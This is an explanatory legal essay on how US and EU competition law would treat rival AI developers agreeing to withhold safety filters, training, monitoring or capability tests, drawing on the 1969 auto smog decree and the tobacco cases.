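# Collusive withholding of AI safety techniques and competition law

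## What competition law forbids and what AI safety techniques are

Collusive withholding of AI safety techniques, or joint withholding, is an agreement between competing AI developers not to develop, use, license, publish or advertise methods that would make their systems less likely to cause harm. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, governs agreements between rivals, mainly through Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union in the EU. No known court ruling in either place concerns joint withholding, so any legal analysis has to rely on the general tests and on older cases about other products, such as cars and cigarettes.

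Both provisions apply to coordination between companies, so a developer does not violate either one merely by deciding on its own not to use a safety technique or to keep it secret.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The Sherman Act, which the U.S. Congress enacted in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce" among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony. The maximum fine is $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, who can also go to prison for up to ten years.

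Courts have long read those words more narrowly than their literal meaning, which would cover many ordinary contracts, since most contracts restrain somebody's trade a little. In *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018), a dispute over the terms that a credit-card company set for shops, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that Section 1 outlaws only unreasonable restraints. A restraint can be unreasonable under either the per se rule or the rule of reason.

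Under the per se rule, courts condemn a small group of agreements without examining their effects, because such agreements almost always reduce competition and output. Generally, only agreements between competitors qualify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, includes price fixing, bid rigging and market division in this group. If two AI developers agreed never to sell access to their models below a certain price, the agreement would be unlawful even if the price were modest and the motive good. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers rivals who promise not to undercut each other so that each can afford its safety research, and concludes that a court could still apply the per se rule.

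Judges are wary of adding to the per se list. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston et al* (2021), a case about limits on what colleges may give their athletes, the justices wrote that courts should first have "considerable experience with the type of restraint at issue" and be able to predict with confidence that it would be struck down in all or almost all instances. An agreement about a new technical method may not meet these conditions, unless a court sees it as a familiar type of agreement in a new setting.

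Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which calls for a detailed look at the market and at what the restraint does there. The U.S. Supreme Court set out three steps in the American Express case, and the burden of proof moves between the parties:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Direct proof can be reduced output, higher prices or decreased quality. Indirect proof consists of market power plus some evidence that the restraint harms competition.
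2. The defendant must then show a procompetitive rationale, meaning a way in which the restraint helps competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

The college sports case went through all three steps. The athletes proved that the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) had the power to set their pay and had used it to hold pay down. The NCAA answered that fans value college sport because it differs from professional sport. The trial court accepted this in part, finding that limits on salary-like payments might help preserve demand. But the athletes also showed that the NCAA could preserve that demand with substantially looser rules on education-related support, such as graduate scholarships and tutoring, and the court struck down the limits on that support. A unanimous U.S. Supreme Court affirmed.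 It cautioned that the steps are not "a rote checklist" and that a business need not find the least restrictive means, since a skilled lawyer can nearly always imagine a less restrictive alternative.

Few plaintiffs get that far. According to a brief by 65 professors, cited in the same judgment, courts have decided 809 of 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977, or 90%, on the ground that the plaintiff failed at the first step. The figure covers rule-of-reason cases generally, so it may overstate the difficulty of a case against competitors. In a footnote to the American Express judgment, the justices explained that a plaintiff who challenges an agreement between competitors does not always need to define the market precisely. Their examples include an agreement among dentists not to share X-rays with insurance companies.

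Some agreements between competitors call for neither the per se rule nor the full three-step rule of reason. If the harm is obvious enough, a court may condemn a restraint after what American lawyers call a "quick look". The U.S. Supreme Court limits this shortcut to restraints so plainly harmful or so plainly harmless that a court can judge them quickly.

### Article 101

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between "undertakings", the treaty's word for businesses, if those agreements may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also covers decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. According to the German legal scholar Lorenz, the effect on trade must be appreciable.

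The treaty's examples include price fixing, market sharing, and agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Section 1 has no such list. The treaty's phrase "technical development" comes close to describing a pact to leave a safety technique undeveloped, but an authority or claimant must still establish that the particular agreement restricts competition by its object or effect.

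A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove its effects. The law firm Willkie gives as examples agreements that fix prices, allocate markets or customers, or limit production. If two AI developers agreed that one would take the French customers and the other the German ones, the agreement would restrict competition by object. For agreements that are not harmful enough by nature, the authority must extensively analyze the effects on the market before it can find a restriction by effect. An agreement between two developers to buy computing capacity together would ordinarily require this analysis. It might lower their costs and prices, or it might give them power over suppliers and make their costs so similar that they compete less hard. Whether the agreement restricts competition depends largely on their combined market share.

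The division between object and effect resembles the American one between the per se rule and the rule of reason, but the match is loose. Article 101(3) lifts the prohibition from an agreement that meets four conditions:

- it improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- it imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to those aims;
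- it does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The paragraph applies to "any agreement", so companies can in principle invoke it even to defend a restriction by object. A defendant under the per se rule has no equivalent defence.

An agreement that Article 101 prohibits is automatically void, so no party can enforce it against another. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, put the maximum fine at 10% of a company's worldwide turnover and add that private damages claims can exceed the fine. They also point out that European competition law can apply to a foreign company with activities or customers in the EU. It can therefore apply to an agreement made in California between two American developers if the agreement affects what they sell in Europe.

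### Safety techniques and their costs

A safety technique is a method that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm. Developers used many such techniques in 2025 and 2026. Some act on a model's inputs and outputs, some on the model itself, some on its behaviour once deployed, and others on the decision to release it.

A filter is typically a separate, smaller model that scores a user's request, the main model's answer, or both, and blocks anything that scores above a set threshold, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Running the filter takes computing power on every request and can delay the answer. It also blocks some legitimate requests, such as a vaccine researcher's question that looks like a dangerous one. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so the developer cannot eliminate these errors by tuning the threshold.

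Safety training changes the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples or ratings of good and bad answers to make it more likely to decline harmful requests and stay within its instructions. The developer pays for the ratings, the researchers and the computing time. The training can also make the model over-cautious or somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. Researchers call this loss an "alignment tax", where "alignment" means the match between a system's behaviour and what its developers intend.

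Monitoring takes place while the system is in use. Automated tools scan conversations for signs of misuse and also scan the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running software. Staff then review the flagged cases. Monitoring requires spending on computing power and wages, and it slows agents down when their actions have to wait for clearance. Some business customers also object to a supplier inspecting their confidential work.

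Dangerous-capability tests, usually run before release, check whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, or whether it could evade human control. Good tests need specialists and computing time, and they can delay a launch. A bad result is a greater burden than the test itself, because the developer may have to add safeguards or hold back the model, and because it leaves a written record that a regulator or court could later demand. Rivals can also test each other's systems. Felstead reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's publicly released models.

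The developer bears all these costs, while much of the harm the techniques prevent would fall on other people. A company that adopts an expensive safeguard alone may lose customers to a faster or more permissive rival. Felstead calls this danger a race to the bottom, in which commercial pressure leads each company to spend too little on safety.

Competition can also push developers to adopt safeguards. A hospital, bank or government department may pay more for a system with better safeguards, and once one developer offers them, the others have to match it or lose the sale. Hua and Belfield call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter" for AI companies, meaning something on which they compete, and note that a company can suffer commercially when it falls short of public expectations. An agreement to do without a safeguard would relieve all its members of this pressure.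 Each would save the cost of the safeguard without fear of losing customers to another member that offered it, and no member would show regulators that the safeguard is practical. This gives developers a motive to withhold safeguards jointly, but it is not evidence that any of them has done so.

### Why the small number of developers matters

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) said these models were in the hands of "a handful of companies". Felstead lists six large American firms as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, which makes the Grok models, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

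A cartel works only if customers cannot easily buy elsewhere. According to Collins, who teaches antitrust law at Georgetown University, the members must control most of the production in the market, and barriers to entry must keep newcomers out. Otherwise a firm outside the cartel can expand and supply what the members hold back. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated this in the college sports case with an older judgment about a joint venture of moving companies that held between 5.1% and 6% of its market. If those companies had cut their output, the firms with the other 94% would have taken over the business, and prices would not have changed.

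By contrast, if most of the frontier developers agreed to withhold a safeguard, customers who wanted it in a leading model would have few alternatives, and a new entrant would have to train a competing model, at very great expense, before it could offer one. Felstead cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the market for foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, has some characteristics of a natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. A small group can also reach an agreement, and notice when a member breaks it, more easily than a large one.

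The inference has limits. The agreement could lose much of its effect if one capable developer outside it had good safeguards and could serve more customers. A market with few sellers is also lawful in itself. Companies in such a market watch one another closely and often make the same choice without any agreement, so matching conduct alone is weak evidence of one.

### The direction of earlier legal writing

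Lawyers who have written about competition law and AI safety have mostly worried that the law impedes cooperation. Hua and Belfield examine fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under European law and suggest how to keep each one lawful. They build on earlier work, including *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) by Brundage and colleagues. Felstead discusses American law and argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter safety cooperation even when it is plainly beneficial.

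These writers are concerned with rivals who want to work together to make AI safer, but rivals can also work together against safety. They could agree that none of them will use a filter that slows their products down, or that none will publish a test that their models would fail. Section 1 and Article 101 apply to those agreements too, and whether they forbid a particular one depends first on what the companies have agreed to withhold.

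## What it means to withhold a safety technique jointly

Suppose three competing frontier developers, A, B and C, supply most of the market for the most capable general models. Each has a filter that stops its model from helping with weapons. The filters have done well in tests but use extra computing power on every request. If the three developers agree to hold their filters back, they are withholding a safety technique jointly. The agreement need not be in writing, and in the EU a concerted practice is enough.

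Such an agreement could take five forms. A, B and C could agree:

- not to develop the filter into a finished product;
- not to deploy it, or to deploy it only on a common date;
- not to exceed the protection that the law requires;
- to keep it from outsiders, or to refuse an outsider's better filter;
- not to tell customers how their products differ in safety.

### Agreements not to develop or deploy the filter

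Suppose the filters still need a year of engineering before they can serve millions of users, and the developers agree to stop that work. In the EU, a claimant could cite the treaty's words on limiting technical development. In the United States, a claimant could call the agreement a pact to slow innovation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could say the same of a proposal for developers to slow capabilities work until safety research catches up. A, B and C would be in a weaker position than that proposal's supporters, because their agreement would slow the safety work itself.

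The claimant might struggle to prove the harm, because nobody can say exactly how well an unfinished filter would have worked or how many customers would have paid for it. Internal test results would help, as would messages in which engineers explain why the work stopped. The developers could divide the work without withholding anything. If A finished the filter and licensed it to B and C, engineers at B and C could work on other tasks and every customer would still get the protection.

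Harm is easier to show when the filters are finished and the developers agree not to deploy them, because a hospital or bank could testify that it wanted one. The claimant might even ask for per se treatment. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes output restrictions as agreements between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of products or services. He quotes the U.S. Supreme Court, which said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. On this view, a model with a filter is a product that A, B and C have agreed not to make available.

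The developers would argue that they sell as much access to their models as before, and perhaps more, because an unfiltered model answers requests that the filter would block. If a court accepted this, it would treat the agreement as one about quality instead of quantity, and per se treatment would be less certain.

In September 2026, Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former second-in-command of the U.S. Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose AI developers to accusations of manipulating quality, a practice in which competitors agree not to improve their products. The warning is reported in paraphrase by Clubic, a French technology news site. *American Express* supports him, because the Supreme Court counted decreased quality there as direct proof of harm to competition. The warning also fits his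 broader argument, in *AI Antitrust Enforcement Supports Consumers, National Security*, that healthy domestic competition will create the right pace for developing safe, high-quality AI.

Still, his warning is one lawyer's opinion about what an accuser could argue, and it doesn't settle whether customers would consider a filter an improvement to the product. A price increase is bad for every buyer, but some buyers might prefer a model without a filter. The filter protects the public from weapons, but it also slows the model and sometimes blocks legitimate questions. A claimant would therefore need evidence that enough customers valued the filter for its absence to count as a loss of quality in the market.

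Agreeing on a common deployment date can still delay a filter, though it looks milder because customers eventually get it. Suppose B could deploy in March, A in June and C in December, and they settle on December. B's customers wait nine months longer, and B loses the chance to win business by being first. If B expects the same arrangement next time, it has little reason to hurry with its next safeguard. A filter that runs on one company's own servers doesn't require the developers to coordinate. They would have a better defence if the technique worked only when all of them switched it on together, as might be true of a warning signal that their systems exchange.

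### Agreements not to exceed the legal minimum

A, B and C could instead agree to do only what the law requires. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts describes the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks, including evaluating the models, reducing risks and reporting incidents. He notes that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. The developers might therefore, for instance, run the filter on the models they sell but agree never to run it on the models their own staff use.

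Europe has a close precedent. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they had worked together on emission-cleaning technology and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. The agreement could be unlawful even if their cars met every emissions limit, because each company had been free to compete by reducing emissions further than the law required. The same reasoning would apply to A, B and C, so the legal risk in the EU is high. In the United States too, a law that sets a minimum standard does not ordinarily permit rivals to agree not to exceed it.

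Liability would be harder to establish if the agreement covered only internal models. Customers don't buy those models, so the claimant would have to show how leaving them unfiltered reduced competition in something the developers sell. The agreement could still seriously endanger the public, but that danger alone would not make it illegal under competition law.

### Agreements that shut out others

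In the fourth variant, a smaller developer, D, also wants a filter. A, B and C license their best filter to one another but agree that none of them will license it to D. D then has to build its own or sell a less protected model, which exposes its users to more risk. Under American law, this could be a group boycott, an agreement between competitors to refuse to deal with another firm. The effect on competition depends largely on how badly D needs the filter. The refusal hardly matters if D can build an equally good one in a month, but it could keep D out of part of the market if hospitals and governments will not buy a model without that particular filter.

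The better technique could also come from an outsider. Suppose E, which makes only filters, offers one that catches more dangerous requests and uses less computing power. A, B and C agree not to buy it because if one did, the others would come under pressure to follow. Their agreement deprives E of its main buyers and the public of better protection. The developers would find this harder to defend than refusing to share their own work, since each could have tested E's filter and decided for itself.

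Huijts thinks Article 101 may allow developers to hold carefully structured discussions on common safety standards, provided that they do not impede others from entering the market or expanding in it. Madhavi Singh raised a related concern on ProMarket about Project Glasswing, an exclusive consortium that Anthropic formed to use its Claude Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in critical digital infrastructure. She warned that the consortium could violate antitrust law and called for regulatory oversight to keep it from becoming a front for an illegal cartel. However, exclusive access to a security tool does not by itself prove a boycott, because some joint projects need to limit their membership to work. A court would have to examine whether this one does.

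### Agreements not to compare safety

In the last variant, A, B and C all deploy their filters, but B's filter catches more dangerous requests than the others. They agree not to publish the results or advertise the difference. A bank that would pay more for the safest model can no longer identify it, so B cannot win the bank's business by being safer and has less reason to spend money on improving its filter. The agreement is easy to overlook because it does not reduce customers' protection immediately, but it can reduce their protection later.

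American precedent is mixed. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court condemned dentists' agreement not to give X-rays to insurers, partly because it denied insurers information they wanted when deciding whether a treatment was worth its cost. But in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court declined to condemn a dental association's limits on advertising without a fuller analysis, because patients find it hard to check dentists' claims about quality and the limits might have kept misleading claims out of the market. A, B and C could make the same argument about AI safety, which buyers also find hard to check. Their argument would be weak if they banned all comparisons, because a shared test with published results would deal with misleading claims and still let customers choose.

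The risk is higher in the EU. In 2025 the European Commission fined carmakers for a cartel that included an agreement not to advertise how recyclable their cars were.

### When one developer withholds alone

If B decides on its own not to use its filter, it makes no agreement and does not violate Section 1 or Article 101. According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*, even the four subscribers who sued AI companies in September 2026 over an alleged joint slowdown in development do not dispute that one company may decide to slow down. They object only to competitors agreeing to do so together.

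American law gives a single company wide freedom to keep a technique to itself. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), which concerned a soap maker that refused to sell to dealers who cut its prices, the Supreme Court held that a private manufacturer may choose whom it deals with, as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. B may therefore normally refuse to license its filter to D, on the same condition.

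The Supreme Court applied this freedom to a powerful company in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A customer of a competing telephone company complained that Verizon had given rivals poor access to its network. The Court rejected the antitrust claim, reasoning that a duty to share can discourage companies from investing and would require judges to set the terms of sharing. Such a duty can also bring rivals into negotiations that make collusion easier, which is directly relevant to a market as small as frontier AI. The Court left some room for exceptional cases, such as a monopolist ending a profitable arrangement with a rival to harm that rival.

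In *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979), Kodak had launched a new pocket camera and a new film for it without warning other camera makers. Berkey, a competitor, argued that Kodak should have disclosed them in advance so that rivals could prepare matching products. A federal appeals court disagreed and held that even a monopolist, acting alone, may normally keep its innovations secret. But it upheld the jury's finding that Kodak had violated Section 1 by arranging with two manufacturers of flash devices to keep new products secret from other camera makers.

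Dominant companies have less freedom in the EU. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, and its examples of abuse include limiting technical development "to the prejudice of consumers". A company is dominant when it has enough market power to act largely independently of its competitors and customers. If B were dominant, D could try to argue that B's refusal to license the filter was an abuse.

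D would probably still lose. The EU courts require a dominant company to license its intellectual property only in exceptional circumstances. In the leading cases, the refusal concerned something indispensable to rivals, threatened to eliminate effective competition, prevented a new product that customers wanted, and had no objective justification. The EU's General Court found such circumstances in 2007, when it upheld the Commission's decision that Microsoft had to give competitors the information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. A filter that D can replace with its own work is not indispensable. B may also not be dominant if A and C are strong competitors.

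### Joint pauses and shared secrets

Joint withholding also differs from a joint pause on capabilities, in which competitors agree to stop making their models more powerful for a time. For example, A, B and C would be pausing if they agreed to release no stronger model until each had a working filter, but they would be jointly withholding if they agreed to release the stronger models without the filters.

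An agreement to pause development may be unlawful even if its purpose is good. Felstead warns that courts could treat a formal pause agreement as a naked output restriction, meaning one that serves no wider joint project, and condemn it per se. The pausing developers could at least point to the danger they wanted to prevent. A, B and C could not make that argument, because their agreement increased the danger in order to save computing costs.

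Developers may also agree to keep certain technical details secret because attackers could use them. Suppose A discovers a wording that gets past all three filters, tells B and C, and all three agree not to publish it until they have fixed the weakness. The filters stay in use, so customers keep their protection and the secrecy disadvantages only attackers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such sharing is of little use if the participants then publish every weakness.

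But A, B and C could easily misuse this argument to hide how their products compare. A buyer can usually learn a great deal from the share of dangerous requests that each filter catches in a standard test, while an attacker can learn very little from it. If A, B and C agree to conceal that figure as well as the wording, security explains only part of their agreement.

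## Agreeing not to develop or adopt: smog controls and cigarettes

The closest American case to an agreement to withhold a finished filter involved car exhaust. In January 1969 the U.S. Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete in pollution control. The case, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, was settled later that year.

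### The joint research programme

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that sunlight turns unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides, much of them from cars, into smog. Los Angeles officials began writing to the carmakers, asking what they would do about it. According to *Before the Muskie Act*, by the car history website Ate Up With Motor, the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA) responded in December 1953 by setting up a committee to study exhaust. In 1955 its members signed a cross-licence, an agreement that lets each company use the others' patents. It required the eleven car and truck makers and three suppliers that took part to share certain emission-control technology royalty-free.

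Sharing made sense, because a device fitted only to Fords would have done little to clean the air of Los Angeles. The cross-licence spread at least one invention, a set of engine adjustments developed by Chrysler and called the Cleaner Air Package. In 1967 American Motors and other companies began switching to it, free of charge, because it was cheaper and simpler than their own systems.

But free sharing also meant that an inventor earned no royalties from its rivals. It could still profit by selling cleaner cars first or taking public credit for them, until January 1958, when the AMA's engineering committee endorsed a single announcement and a uniform adoption date for any smog device. Chrysler and General Motors (GM) felt that Ford had gained a publicity advantage by talking about its work on a catalyst, a material that helps to break down pollutants in exhaust. The common adoption date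 left the companies with little commercial reason to finish early.

In this way, joint research can become a means of delay even if the researchers are competent and sincere. S. Smith Griswold, who ran air pollution control in Los Angeles County, said in a 1964 speech quoted in The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* that the carmakers' arrangement had apparently served "to guarantee that no manufacturer would break ranks".

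### The delays that the government alleged

The first delay concerned gases that leak past an engine's pistons into the crankcase, the compartment beneath them. Older cars vented these gases into the air. A valve and a tube could return them to the engine to be burned, and would cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to a TIME report published a week after the lawsuit began. The carmakers fitted the device to cars for California from 1961 and for the whole country from the 1963 model year. The Justice Department alleged that they could have fitted it nationwide a year earlier but had agreed to wait.

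This part of the government's case looks strong on feasibility, since the companies were already selling cars with the device in California. The evidence about their motives is also unflattering. The AMA announced the California plan in November 1959, just before state health officials were due to set exhaust limits. The research director of American Motors wrote in a memorandum, which a grand jury later obtained, that the timing might slow regulation. The national announcement came in December 1961, four months after a member of President Kennedy's cabinet had threatened to ask for a federal law.

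The second delay concerned tailpipe exhaust. A 1960 California law required exhaust controls on most new cars one year after a state board approved two suitable devices. Chrysler's engineers decided in March 1962 that the Cleaner Air Package could meet the state's limits. When Chrysler announced in November that it would test the package on production cars, other AMA members privately criticised the company for breaking the policy of moving together.

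In January 1964 the engineering committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA) resolved that members should aim to meet California's exhaust-control requirement only from the 1967 model year. Its secretary, William Sherman, wrote in March of "holding the line" until then. If California approved outsiders' devices soon, he wrote, the companies would probably have to say that they lacked the engineering time to fit them to 1966 cars. In June the state board approved four devices, all developed outside the car industry, which made exhaust controls compulsory on most 1966 models. In August the four big carmakers announced that they would fit their own control systems to most of their 1966 cars for California.

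The Justice Department alleged that executives had lied when they called the 1966 date technologically impossible. The August announcement supports the allegation, since it is hard to see what engineering obstacle could have disappeared in two months. The announcement is weaker evidence that good controls were available. Ate Up With Motor also reports that when California's board tested 532 cars from the 1966 model year, more than half exceeded the state's limits. The carmakers blamed poor maintenance, but a company acting alone might honestly have wanted another year of work. The government objected to the companies settling the date together.

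In 1964, carmakers briefly competed on exhaust controls, the kind of competition the policy had been holding back. Chrysler supplied Los Angeles County with cars fitted with its package, and the county said it would buy only Chryslers with the package for its fleet of 4,000 vehicles. Ford then began fitting exhaust controls to some cars for the county. A single large buyer had given carmakers a reason to compete on cleaner exhaust, even though most of the benefit went to the public rather than the driver.

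The government also alleged that the carmakers had used the cross-licence to limit what they paid outside inventors for patents. None of the four devices that California approved in 1964 reached a new car. The rejections alone are weak evidence of collusion, because each carmaker was free to prefer its own system. An agreement on what to pay would matter more, because inventors of exhaust equipment had few other customers. California's health department reported in 1967 that the industry's rejection of outside technology had also removed much of the carmakers' own incentive to develop devices.

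During the 1964 model year, Ford removed the crankcase device from most of its cars, except in states that required it. If Ford made that choice alone, it did not violate Section 1, even though the removal caused as much extra pollution as it would have under an agreement with other automakers.

### The complaint and the companies' answer

The Justice Department investigated for several years before it sued. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring serious federal charges, heard evidence for eighteen months and returned no indictment. Prosecutors had not asked for one, according to *Brief for the States of Alabama, et al., as Amici Curiae*. Department lawyers had recommended a criminal case in a 1968 memorandum, which a congressman made public in 1971. The Pop History Dig attributes the decision to bring a civil case instead partly to a long-standing policy of reserving criminal charges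 for price fixing and other traditional offences that were unquestionably illegal. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who had urged the department to sue, called the carmakers' conduct "product fixing", but that was a new idea in antitrust law.

The complaint covered research, development, manufacture and installation of pollution controls, as well as the purchase of patents from others. It named GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the AMA as defendants, and seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. The government asked for an order against future collusion but not for damages.

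The companies denied wrongdoing. Their best argument was that the federal government had encouraged them to work together on pollution. Chrysler warned that the lawsuit would discourage the kind of joint effort the government claimed to want. Lloyd Cutler, the AMA's lawyer, told the judge he knew of no earlier case against an industry for exchanging technology to solve a public health problem.

That argument does much to justify the committee and the cross-licence, but much less to justify the uniform date. Engineers can exchange test results, and companies can license one another's patents, while each company still decides for itself when to install a device. Official encouragement to develop devices also doesn't imply permission to withhold them. The companies might have replied that none of them wanted to bear the cost of a device before its rivals did, but in that case a common date would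 have protected them from competition.

### The 1969 decree, term by term

The parties negotiated for eight months and agreed on a consent decree, which Judge Jesse Curtis approved in October 1969. Its central provision barred the defendants from conspiring to prevent or limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of emission controls. Other terms dealt with the practices that had made delay possible.

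The defendants could no longer exchange confidential information about emission-control technology. A company that knows how far its rivals have progressed can judge how long to delay its own work without falling behind. This term was the most likely to obstruct honest research as well, because engineers working on the same problem often need to discuss unpublished results.

The automakers could not agree to delay installing smog controls or otherwise restrict one another's decisions on installation dates. They also had to stop making joint statements to regulators on emission and safety standards. If GM, Ford and Chrysler all tell an official in one document that a deadline is impossible, the official cannot learn from it that one of them could meet the deadline. Separate statements give each company an opportunity, and perhaps a motive, to contradict the others.

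The decree ended the 1955 cross-licence and barred new ones that covered patents not yet obtained, because a promise to give away future inventions reduces the reward for making them. The carmakers also had to license the patents already in the pool, without royalties, to anyone who asked, including the outside firms that had been trying to sell them equipment.

Two further provisions protected independent inventors. The carmakers could not jointly assess what an outsider's patent was worth, and they could not agree to buy rights only if the inventor offered the same terms to the others. Such an agreement would have stopped an inventor from charging one company extra for early or exclusive access. Finally, the carmakers could not agree to restrict publicity about their research.

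### What the smog case proves

The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the alleged agreement had existed or whether it broke the law. The four carmakers and the AMA admitted nothing and paid no fine. Judge Curtis of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the decree in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), noting that the defendants would not have settled if they had been required to admit liability. States and cities had asked for such an admission to help their own damages claims, which they went on to pursue separately.

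A judgment that the government wins at trial can serve as initial proof in a private antitrust case, but Congress excluded consent decrees entered before any testimony. Claimants could still show good cause to obtain the grand jury's evidence, which Judge Curtis placed in the Justice Department's keeping.

The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in March 1970 in a brief unsigned order, which upheld the way the case had ended without endorsing the theory behind it. The closest thing to a legal ruling is a sentence in the decree, as the court later restated it, that the complaint stated a valid claim under Section 1. But the defendants consented to that wording, so no one argued against it.

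The case shows that the Justice Department was willing to treat an agreement to delay a safety device as a restraint of trade, even though the companies had not fixed prices or divided markets and had worked on the device in the name of public health. A prosecutor could cite the decree to show that this enforcement theory is more than fifty years old, though a defendant could answer that no court has had to accept it.

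### How the decree changed in 1982

Some of the most important terms would lapse after ten years unless the court extended them. In August 1981 the Justice Department and the companies agreed not to renew them. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and in November Judge Curtis set the agreement aside. As reported in Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the department had skipped a statutory requirement to explain the change, discuss alternatives and invite public comment.

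A year later the parties returned with a revised decree, which Judge Curtis approved in November 1982. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) kept the bans on conspiring to hold back emission controls and on agreeing to delay their installation. It dropped the prohibition on exchanging confidential information and expressly allowed otherwise lawful agreements for joint research. The carmakers could again submit joint statements to regulators, but they could not agree not to submit their own. Chrysler, for instance, could sign a shared statement and still tell an official separately that it was ready sooner.

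Four practices that had been prohibited now only had to be disclosed. If a defendant agreed with another manufacturer to cross-license future patents, restrict research publicity, value outsiders' patents jointly or insist on equal purchase terms, it had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. Filing an agreement did not make it lawful, and the department could still sue over it. The defendants still had to license the old pooled patents for free, and the trade association had to give the Environmental Protection Agency copies of many shared technical reports. The whole decree was to expire after five years.

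Judge Curtis gave no reason for these changes in the judgment beyond declaring it to be in the public interest. The changes seem intended to stop the decree from deterring lawful research, since they mostly removed limits on working together and left the limits on delay in place. Nader argued in *Smelly Business* that relaxing the decree had freed the carmakers to present a common position on what they could and could not do about emissions. He also quoted a 1999 *New York Times* report in which unnamed car executives described a recent "gentleman's agreement" not to compete on environmental issues. That account is hearsay and no court tested it, but it is a reason not to assume that a decree ends the conduct it forbids.

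The 1982 version is the more useful model for joint research on AI safety. It separates exchanging knowledge, which may speed up a technique's development, from agreeing on when anyone may use the technique.

### The cigarette makers' understanding

Unlike the smog case, the cigarette case led to findings by a judge after a full trial. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. found that the major American cigarette companies had for decades run a scheme to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court largely upheld her decision in 2009.

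The companies' joint research also dates from December 1953, when their executives met in New York to discuss new evidence that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice. The next month they announced a research committee and promised to support independent study of smoking and health. Kessler found that the committee and its successor served largely to protect the industry's public and legal position, and that much of the work they funded avoided the question of whether smoking caused disease.

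She also made findings about an understanding that companies would not do certain biological research in their own laboratories, which could include painting tar on mice or exposing animals to smoke. This research threatened the industry because a company that found tumours would have had evidence against its own product. In a 1968 paper, Helmut Wakeham, who led research at Philip Morris, referred to a "gentleman's agreement" on the subject but wrote that he believed some major companies were increasing their biological work. Philip Morris later bought a laboratory in Germany and had sensitive studies done there.

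This cheating doesn't disprove the understanding. Members of price cartels often undercut one another in secret, and their agreements are still illegal. But cheating reduces the harm, so a court weighing effects would want to know how much research the understanding stopped.

The findings about Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, concern a cigarette that its scientists, led by James Mold, developed using the metal palladium as a catalyst. In tests, tar from the treated tobacco caused far fewer tumours on the skin of mice. This did not prove that the cigarette would be safer for people, but it was promising enough that Liggett prepared a version for sale in the late 1970s, which it then shelved.

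There are two accounts of why Liggett withheld its safer cigarette. Its lawyers feared that advertising the product would amount to admitting that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous, at a time when smokers were suing. Mold also testified that he had been told someone at Philip Morris had threatened to "clobber" Liggett if it went ahead. If the lawyers' fear was the whole explanation, Liggett acted alone and Section 1 would not apply. If Liggett gave in to the threat, a claimant could argue that the two companies had reached an understanding, but Mold's second-hand account would be weak evidence of one by itself.

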